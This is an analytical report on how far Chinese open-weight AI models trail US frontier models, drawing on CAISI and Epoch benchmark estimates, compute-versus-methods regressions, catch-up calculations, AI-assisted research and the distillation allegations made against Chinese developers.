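CAISI estimates longer lags than Epoch does. In its evaluation of 1 May 2026, it put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In July CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released two months before GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.8, released less than three weeks before it.

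CAISI's scores show where the difference comes from.

| Test | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 81% | 75% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | Yes | 71% | 39% | 32% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 78% | 42% | 44% |
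| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 79% | not reported | 46% |

V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test. It is 34 points behind on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

Public tests can overstate how close a trailing model is to the frontier. Test questions and answers circulate online and end up in training data, so a model may reproduce a solution it was trained on. Even without such leaks, a developer can choose training tasks that resemble a well-known test and keep the changes that raise the score. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Developers also choose which results to publish on release day.

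Easy tests also hide differences between models. When every strong model scores over 95%, as in the mathematics row, a better model can't score much higher. This happens whether a test is public or secret, and it explains part of the pattern in the table. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet GPT-5.5 leads by more than 30 points because the test's security problems are still hard and require many steps. In late 2025, CAISI found the same split in Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but solved 40% of the tasks on the security test Cybench, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

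Open-weight models also lag further on private tests than on public ones across a wider set of benchmarks. One way to measure the lag is to count the months between a closed model first passing a threshold on a benchmark, such as 50% or 55%, and an open-weight model doing the same. Over 17 benchmarks, this method put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests in spring 2026, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

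The private-test figure could be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some closed developers have also had more contact with supposedly private tests, as OpenAI did when it had access to FrontierMath problems. However, the gap could be larger on real work, because real work resembles benchmarks even less than private tests do and the leading developers have more business customers to learn from.

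Popularity votes give the smallest gap. The Stanford AI Index put the American lead over China at 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, the voting site also known as LMArena. That percentage has no clear meaning, because Arena's scale has an arbitrary starting point. If the top model had about 1,500 points, adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, which means people would prefer the top model's answers to the best Chinese model's about 56% of the time. Voters also tend to ask short questions that several models can answer well, so Arena measures everyday appeal better than it measures the limits of a model's ability.

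### How reliable are CAISI's estimates?

CAISI's method has several weak points:

- Outsiders cannot check PortBench. Publishing it would ruin it as a private test, but until then nobody else can tell whether its tasks happen to suit American models.
- The weights are a matter of judgement. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight. In the V4 Pro evaluation, computer security and abstract reasoning had one test each, so each of those tests counted as much as three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro did poorly on both.
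- V4 Pro's security score is partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.
- The set of tests changed. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5, is missing from the results for GLM-5.2.

Some of the apparent progress between CAISI's two estimates, from eight months behind in May to six in July, may come from the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on most of the tests given to both, and GLM-5.2 was clearly better only in computer security.

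CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The White House had ordered such evaluations as part of its plan to keep the United States ahead.

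There is little sign that politics changed the measurements. CAISI committed to its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent. The eight-month estimate is consistent with the 8 to 10 months that people with no connection to the US government found on private tests.

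CAISI's estimates are therefore a fair guide to how followers perform on unfamiliar and difficult tasks, while Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap is closer to what a customer sees on well-known benchmarks.

### How close was Kimi K3?

In July 2026, K3 revived the argument over how far low-cost models trail the frontier. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk put the American lead at weeks. Moonshot AI's own results for K3 seem to support this. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those three models had come out 49, 7 and 37 days before K3, respectively.

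But the 35 benchmarks are a lopsided sample. scaling01 notes that 24 of them test vision or agentic tasks. None covers computer security, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and few test mathematics. The results are good evidence that K3 was near the frontier in coding, but weak evidence of its overall rank. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the latest American models in computer security, the only field in which government testers examined it.

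scaling01 applied the same two methods to two composite indexes.

| Index | Lag by matching | Lag by trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The estimated gap depends more on the choice of index than on the choice of method. K3 performs best on agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it estimates each test's difficulty from the data, whereas Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand.

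The ECI figure also has problems. Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the few results available. These included FrontierMath, chess puzzles and factual questions, but little coding, at which K3 excels. The score was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. An earlier estimate, converted from K3's Artificial Analysis score, was 158.3.

On Epoch's May table, those few points cover most of the disputed range of lags. GPT-5.5 passed the top of the interval 2.8 months before K3's launch, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed the bottom 7.1 months before. The ECI evidence therefore counts against a lag of weeks, but it is too imprecise to distinguish three months from seven. Four to five months is a reasonable central estimate for general ability, and a lag of weeks is plausible for coding alone.

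Projecting current trends forward gives a longer lag. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for a limited group of organisations, and scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161. If the mid-2026 trends continue, Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot AI's models, which are improving faster, would reach it in December 2026.

Backward-looking lags also leave out how far ahead the unmatched models are. K3 had not reached Mythos Preview's level, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead did not affect the matching result. Closed developers sometimes keep their best models private for months, for commercial or safety reasons, which Epoch gives as one reason its estimates may understate the true gap.

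### Is the gap narrowing?

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 points in different directions:

- Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026, which is a slight widening.
- The threshold method, applied to 17 benchmarks, gives the smallest lag around R1's release in January 2025 and a growing one from then until spring 2026.
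- In computer security the lag shrank. Britain's AI Security Institute measured 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*.
- K3 narrowed the gap in points. At 155.5 it was about 4.5 points below Claude Fable 5, while the average gap between open and closed models from January to May had been 8.

Extending the trend lines gives conflicting forecasts. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI, Chinese models never catch up. This may be partly because the Artificial Analysis index stops at 100, so the leaders' scores rise more slowly as they approach the limit, while the ECI has no ceiling.

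The newest results come from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 that Moonshot AI announced in late October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights on 4 November.

K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra put it at the frontier only briefly. By early December, after Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article also reports that on another measure, the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro had matched an American closed model within 93 days.

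Both results can be true, because K3.1 Pro may have equalled a three-month-old model while the newest American models moved well beyond that level. K3 was much closer to the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index in July, but the two scores may come from different versions of the index, so the change does not measure how much the gap widened. Matching one model after 93 days also does not prove that the general lag is three months, since a comparison with a different American model or on a private test could give a longer one.

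These figures fit a roughly steady lag with large swings around it. R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro each brought the followers unusually close for a few weeks before the leaders pulled away again. Showing that the gap is closing for good would require several releases in a row that shorten the lag on the same set of private tests, and no published series shows that yet.

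## How much of a lead comes from computing power, and how much from better methods?

Estimates of how much frontier progress comes from computing power range from about half to nearly 90%. Better methods matter more below the frontier. They let a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute match the leader's older models after one to three years, or in about a year if its own compute is growing fast. The split between computing power and methods affects how long a lead lasts, because a rival can copy a method but has to buy or rent the chips.

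### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from methods using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. They estimated each model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens, then fitted this equation:

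log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 100%, so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which raises the score from 50% to 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures one company's "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to a single model.

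Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period term for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69, and 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5. Matching a model from that period with the methods of early 2023 would therefore have taken about 7.5 times as much compute.

Developers differed more than that. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for release period.

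Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer's identity explained 14–18%. Almost half was specific to individual models. Compute mattered much more for the best models, as shown in the table, which compares the best model in the data at the start and end of the study, and the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. Contributions are in log-odds and rounded.

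| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | up about 5,000-fold | down 50-fold |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the rise in performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute at the start and 88% at the end, which they summarise as 80–90%. For the small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. When small developers are included, the cut was nearly 8,000-fold.

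The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute. When they repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, MATH Level 5, compute's share at the frontier was 73–75%. Shared progress on that test was equivalent to using 11 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 times in the original analysis, perhaps because some developers had worked specifically on mathematics.

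### How solid is the 80–90%?

The weakest part is the comparison between the two top models. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the data for the first period, but OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is over 12 times the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. The 5,000-fold increase therefore overstates how fast compute grew at the frontier.

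The training compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed it, so the study relies on an outside estimate equivalent to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times Luong's figure for Grok 4, which she lists as the largest American training run of 2025. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would explain 2.2 of the 2.5 points in the table.

The result depends more on the coefficient. When the researchers looked only at the larger models of major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 points instead of 0.79. At that rate, the original 5,000-fold increase explains 1.7 of the 2.5 points. With the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 as well, compute explains 1.3 points, or about half.

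Compute remained the main driver when the researchers excluded all models with outside estimates of this kind. But they also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data did not count the compute such models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, but compute was still the main driver. The data end in March 2025, before the release of almost every model that customers now use.

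Estimates for individual companies are uncertain too. In the regression, OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as a small developer and 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. The standard error for OpenAI is nearly as large as the effect, so the 4.6 figure is not good evidence for Liang's estimate that Chinese developers needed four times the compute, even though the two are close.

A different method gives compute a smaller role. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and included reasoning models. They assumed that

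capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained each generation with one recipe. They then measured how fast b had risen among the best models. The result was 0.3 units a year, while frontier capability as a whole rose 0.55 units a year. Better methods would then account for slightly more than half of the progress.

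However, the yearly gain from methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, which would put their share between 18% and 91%. Both studies are consistent with compute providing half or more of frontier progress, but neither can establish a precise share.

### An efficiency gain helps leaders and followers differently

According to Pilz and colleagues, a better training method reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, which they call the access effect, and raises the capability that a fixed amount of compute can produce, which they call the performance effect. Cheaper chips have the same two effects. The cost of training an image recognition model to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

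Suppose a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual each want to build a model that can do a certain task. At first none has enough compute. After one improvement in methods, the large developer can build one. After another, the medium-sized developer can too, and eventually so can the individual. But the large developer has used the same improvements to build more capable models, so it is still ahead when the others succeed.

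The performance effect dominates when a better model is always worth having. In share trading or a lawsuit, for example, a small advantage over the opponent can bring most of the reward. The effect also dominates when a model must reach a certain level to be useful for a job. Until the next efficiency gain, the developer with the most compute may be the only one able to sell that service.

The access effect dominates when performance approaches a ceiling. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute scores 50% when the leader scores 69%, but 90% when the leader scores 95%. The gap shrinks from 19 points to 5 with the same compute ratio. The ceiling can also be practical, since users gain little from further improvements to a model that already writes acceptable summaries.

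### How long does a follower have to wait?

The access effect allows a rough calculation. Suppose a leader has just trained a model, and a follower has a tenth as much compute. If better methods divide the compute required by a every year, the follower can match that model when a^t = 10, so the wait t in years is:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln a

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up technological change, cites an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. At that rate (a = 3), the wait is 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.1 years.

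The follower can also buy more chips. If its training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait becomes:

t = ln 10 ÷ (ln a + ln g)

The same paper estimates that compute for notable frontier models grows about 4.5-fold a year. A follower whose compute grew at that rate would wait only 2.30 ÷ (1.10 + 1.50) years, or about 11 months.

The leader's compute also grows during those months. If both developers' compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the follower always has a tenth as much and reaches the leader's level 11 months late. If the leader's compute grows 4.5-fold but the follower's only threefold, the leader's advantage rises from 10-fold to 15-fold in a year, and the follower's delay grows from about 13 months to 15. Limits on a follower's chip supply can therefore lengthen a lead even while the follower's compute is growing.

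The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Both developers get every new method at the same time. Secrets lengthen the wait.
- A new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it saves more in large training runs, leaders gain more from it.
- Capability depends only on training compute and methods. A follower that learns from the leader's outputs can arrive sooner, and one without good data arrives later.
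- The rates of improvement stay constant, and training takes no time.

These assumptions do not fit recent history well. By Luong's figures, the largest American training run of 2025 used about 33 times the compute of the largest Chinese one. With a = 3 and g = 4.5, that gap implies a wait of 16 months, but most estimates of the actual lag are between four and eight months. With the same values, a six-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of less than fourfold.

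One explanation is that the largest training run is a poor guide to the best model, because a developer's models can differ so much in efficiency. Followers may also use better methods than the leaders did, or save compute by distilling the leaders' models. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what would lengthen or shorten a lead than for predicting how long it will last.

### How fast are methods improving?

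Estimates of *a* vary by a factor of about three, even before counting their margins of error. The table shows what each central estimate implies for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Wait with fixed compute | Wait if compute grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and extrapolation, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 37 months | 12 months |
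| Earlier survey of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 11 months |
| Regression on 809 models, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5-fold | 22 months | 10 months |
| Epoch's capability scores | 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |

The third row spreads the 7.5-fold gain found by Mertens and colleagues over the about 20 months between the midpoints of their first and last periods. But in their data the whole gain had arrived by the second period, so a steady yearly rate may be the wrong way to describe such progress.

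Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly gain from better methods has a range from 1 to 50. At 1, methods would not be improving and a follower with fixed compute would never catch up, while at 50 it would catch up in seven months. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using the Llama 2 models and 20-fold using the Llama 3.1 models, and the researchers do not know why.

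The choice between these estimates matters most for a developer that cannot get more chips. For a developer whose compute is growing quickly, all four central estimates give a wait of 8 to 12 months.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The first row of the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had made training more efficient, and to check an earlier estimate that better methods had increased efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same accuracy.

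Most components saved less than half the compute. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold one.

The researchers then compared two designs at different scales. The older one, the LSTM, reads text in order and carries forward a running memory. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of most language models, compares each token directly with earlier ones. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a 29th to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimated that moving from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

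A change in training recipes brought another gain that grows with scale. Developers used to enlarge their models faster than their training data, until a 2022 study showed that the two should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 scale, this change cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. They put the total gain from all improvements, including smaller ones such as mixture of experts, at 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that total depends on scale.

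For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total improvement could be as little as 20-fold over 11 years, or about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait more than eight years instead of two.

Such gains favour leaders because the same invention helps developers with more compute more. Between 10^16 FLOP and the 2023 level, the total improvement rises by about 2.3 times for each tenfold increase in compute. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both adopt the new methods, the leader's advantage grows from 10-fold to about 23-fold, measured by how much compute the old methods would have needed to match each developer's model.

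Leaders may also discover these gains first. A method that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment, so a developer without much compute may discard it.

The largest numbers in this study are extrapolations from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to the 2023 reference level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimated saving from the transformer is sensitive to small errors in the slope, and better-tuned LSTMs could shrink it. The researchers also ran no experiments on training data, which they treat as a modest factor based on other studies. Data could explain the rapid efficiency gains that Mertens and colleagues found in small models after 2022. Their figures also leave out the compute used for a teacher model, so a distilled model looks more efficient than it was.

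Methods that work best at large scale probably put university groups and small start-ups further behind the leaders than they put DeepSeek behind OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about 250 times the compute of the study's 2023 reference level. A developer training at that scale can already discover and use most of these methods.

### Secrets, staff and data

Leading AI developers publish much less about their methods than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, by contrast, have published detailed reports on their models. American developers can use Chinese methods without revealing their own, which should help them stay ahead.

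If half of a threefold yearly gain in methods (measured in logarithms) stayed secret, the follower's methods would improve only 1.7-fold a year. By the catch-up formula, a follower whose compute grows 4.5-fold a year would then need over 13 months to match the leader's current model, instead of 11. Later models would take even longer to match as the leader's unshared methods accumulated.

By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought staff changing companies had become the main way efficiency improvements spread. Even very senior people move. According to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Jeff Dean, who helped build much of Google's computing infrastructure, left after 27 years to start an independent research company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Departing researchers can take their experience and knowledge of methods with them, but not their employer's computing power.

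Google's record in 2026 also shows that compute alone does not secure a lead. Google had its own chips throughout, and its parent company expected to spend about $205 billion that year on AI infrastructure and other investments. Yet in July none of Google's models were among the ten most used on OpenRouter. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) linked the company's difficulties partly to staff unhappiness over a Pentagon contract, though Google disputed this. By November Google had released four new Gemini models and was competing more closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

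Data could either narrow or widen a lead. Everyone can use public text, and better filtering lets a follower do more with the same compute. In one comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, while the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. But if one company held much of the remaining high-quality data, its rivals could not make up for that simply by buying chips. The most popular developers collect the most data of this kind, such as customer conversations and records of agents at work.

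### Reasoning models and the compute used to answer

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after pre-training, and these differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. Pre-training has improved again since GPT-5.3. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison, and the sample of test text was small.

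Epoch researchers cited by Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Such a method can spread quickly while it still takes little compute to adopt. DeepSeek needed few chips to add reasoning to R1, which appeared within months of OpenAI's first reasoning models. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could close the whole gap by copying such a method, but only if the leader did not also have it.

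That advantage fades as leaders put more compute into the new method. Moonshot AI used millions of practice environments for K3, which suggests that reinforcement learning is no longer a small added expense. Having more chips also helps when models answer questions, because a developer can let them think longer and run several attempts at once.

### AI that does AI research

The developer with the best model can use it to improve its methods before anyone else has access to it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much this might help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to make as much progress as the others made in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The two models came out about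 four months apart, which is close to some estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. But the pilot tested only one engineering task, and research also involves deciding what to work on.

Models do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real progress. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. GPT-6 Astra did best but still fell short of the human result, even though it had probably learned about the human method during training.

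AI agents get better research results when success is easy to measure. Anthropic gave agents an open AI safety problem: whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents came close to solving it in 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports. If that saving was all chip time, the same chips could serve 25% more requests, making AI research a partial substitute for more hardware.

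Google DeepMind tested whether using AI in development had sped up its overall progress and found no significant effect. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises the company's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote over 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human editing. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference could be due to chance. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

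Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improving AI with speeding up the company's work, according to Mint. He may have been describing newer models, but he gave no measurements separating AI's contribution from that of extra compute. The October report is better evidence, although part of it relies on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models. Staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Using its own version of the Epoch index, OpenAI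 estimated its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, while Epoch estimated 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024.

If a leader improved 30% faster than its follower, its lead would grow by 3.6 months every year. At 17%, the difference between OpenAI's figure and Epoch's, it would grow by two months. This is true only if the follower does not speed up as well, and followers can use open-weight agents and, where they have access, the leaders' own products. The lead grows only from the part of the speed-up that comes from models the leader keeps to itself.

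Automated research also needs chips. At API prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day in October, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. The experiments need additional computing power. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as agents remove other bottlenecks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If so, followers with few chips would fall behind in methods as well as computing power, because they could run less automated research.

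Forecasts differ on how soon this could happen. Most of the researchers interviewed for an October 2026 report by Gladstone AI expected self-improvement to emerge within three to 12 months, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "pretty far" from the end state of self-improvement (Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If one developer reached that point first, its rate of improvement would keep rising, so the catch-up formula would no longer apply.

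## Can a follower catch up by training on a leader's outputs?

A follower can only partly catch up by training on a leader's outputs. It can cheaply learn much of what the leader's public models do on short tasks, but it still needs its own pre-trained model and plenty of computing power, and it can't start copying until the leader gives customers access. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how much training on leaders' outputs contributed to Kimi K3 or any other Chinese model.

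### How distillation works

Developers call the model that learns the student and the model it copies the teacher. Published descriptions of distillation include these steps:

1. The student's developer chooses prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as repairing software or using a web browser.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the reasoning behind them if the teacher shows it.
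3. It removes bad examples, for instance by running the code or checking the answer to a mathematics problem.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the rest. The training software adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's text more likely, one token at a time.
5. It may then add reinforcement learning.

The teacher can help with the last step too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

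In 2025, DeepSeek measured how much ability distillation transfers when it made smaller models from R1. It fine-tuned existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with worked solutions. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models with reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
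|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same base model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The larger student reached 87–91% of its teacher's scores and easily beat the model that learned by trial and error. The smallest student learned far less from the same examples. A follower therefore needs a strong base model before a leader's outputs help much. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that the result depends partly on how many outputs the follower obtains and how much compute it has for training.

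Distillation mainly saves work after pre-training, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. He expects measures against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on computing power to have a major effect on the large pre-training runs behind new flagships.

### When is it allowed?

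Developers routinely distil their own models, as Moonshot AI did when it combined nine specialised teacher models into K3. They can also train on another company's model if its licence permits it, as R1's does.

The dispute is over closed models, whose terms of use often forbid customers to train other models on the outputs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without permission, typically using fake accounts and stolen payment details.

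Training on a leader's outputs can break the company's terms without being theft. The research group LawAI points out that ordinary outputs are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can obtain them.

### The allegations before Kimi K3

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, shortly after R1's release. DeepSeek's researchers later told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model included some AI-written text.

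OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to Congress in February 2026. Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models". The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Google did not name anyone, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic made a much more specific accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In September, Anthropic published further counts and said it had found campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February.

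| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

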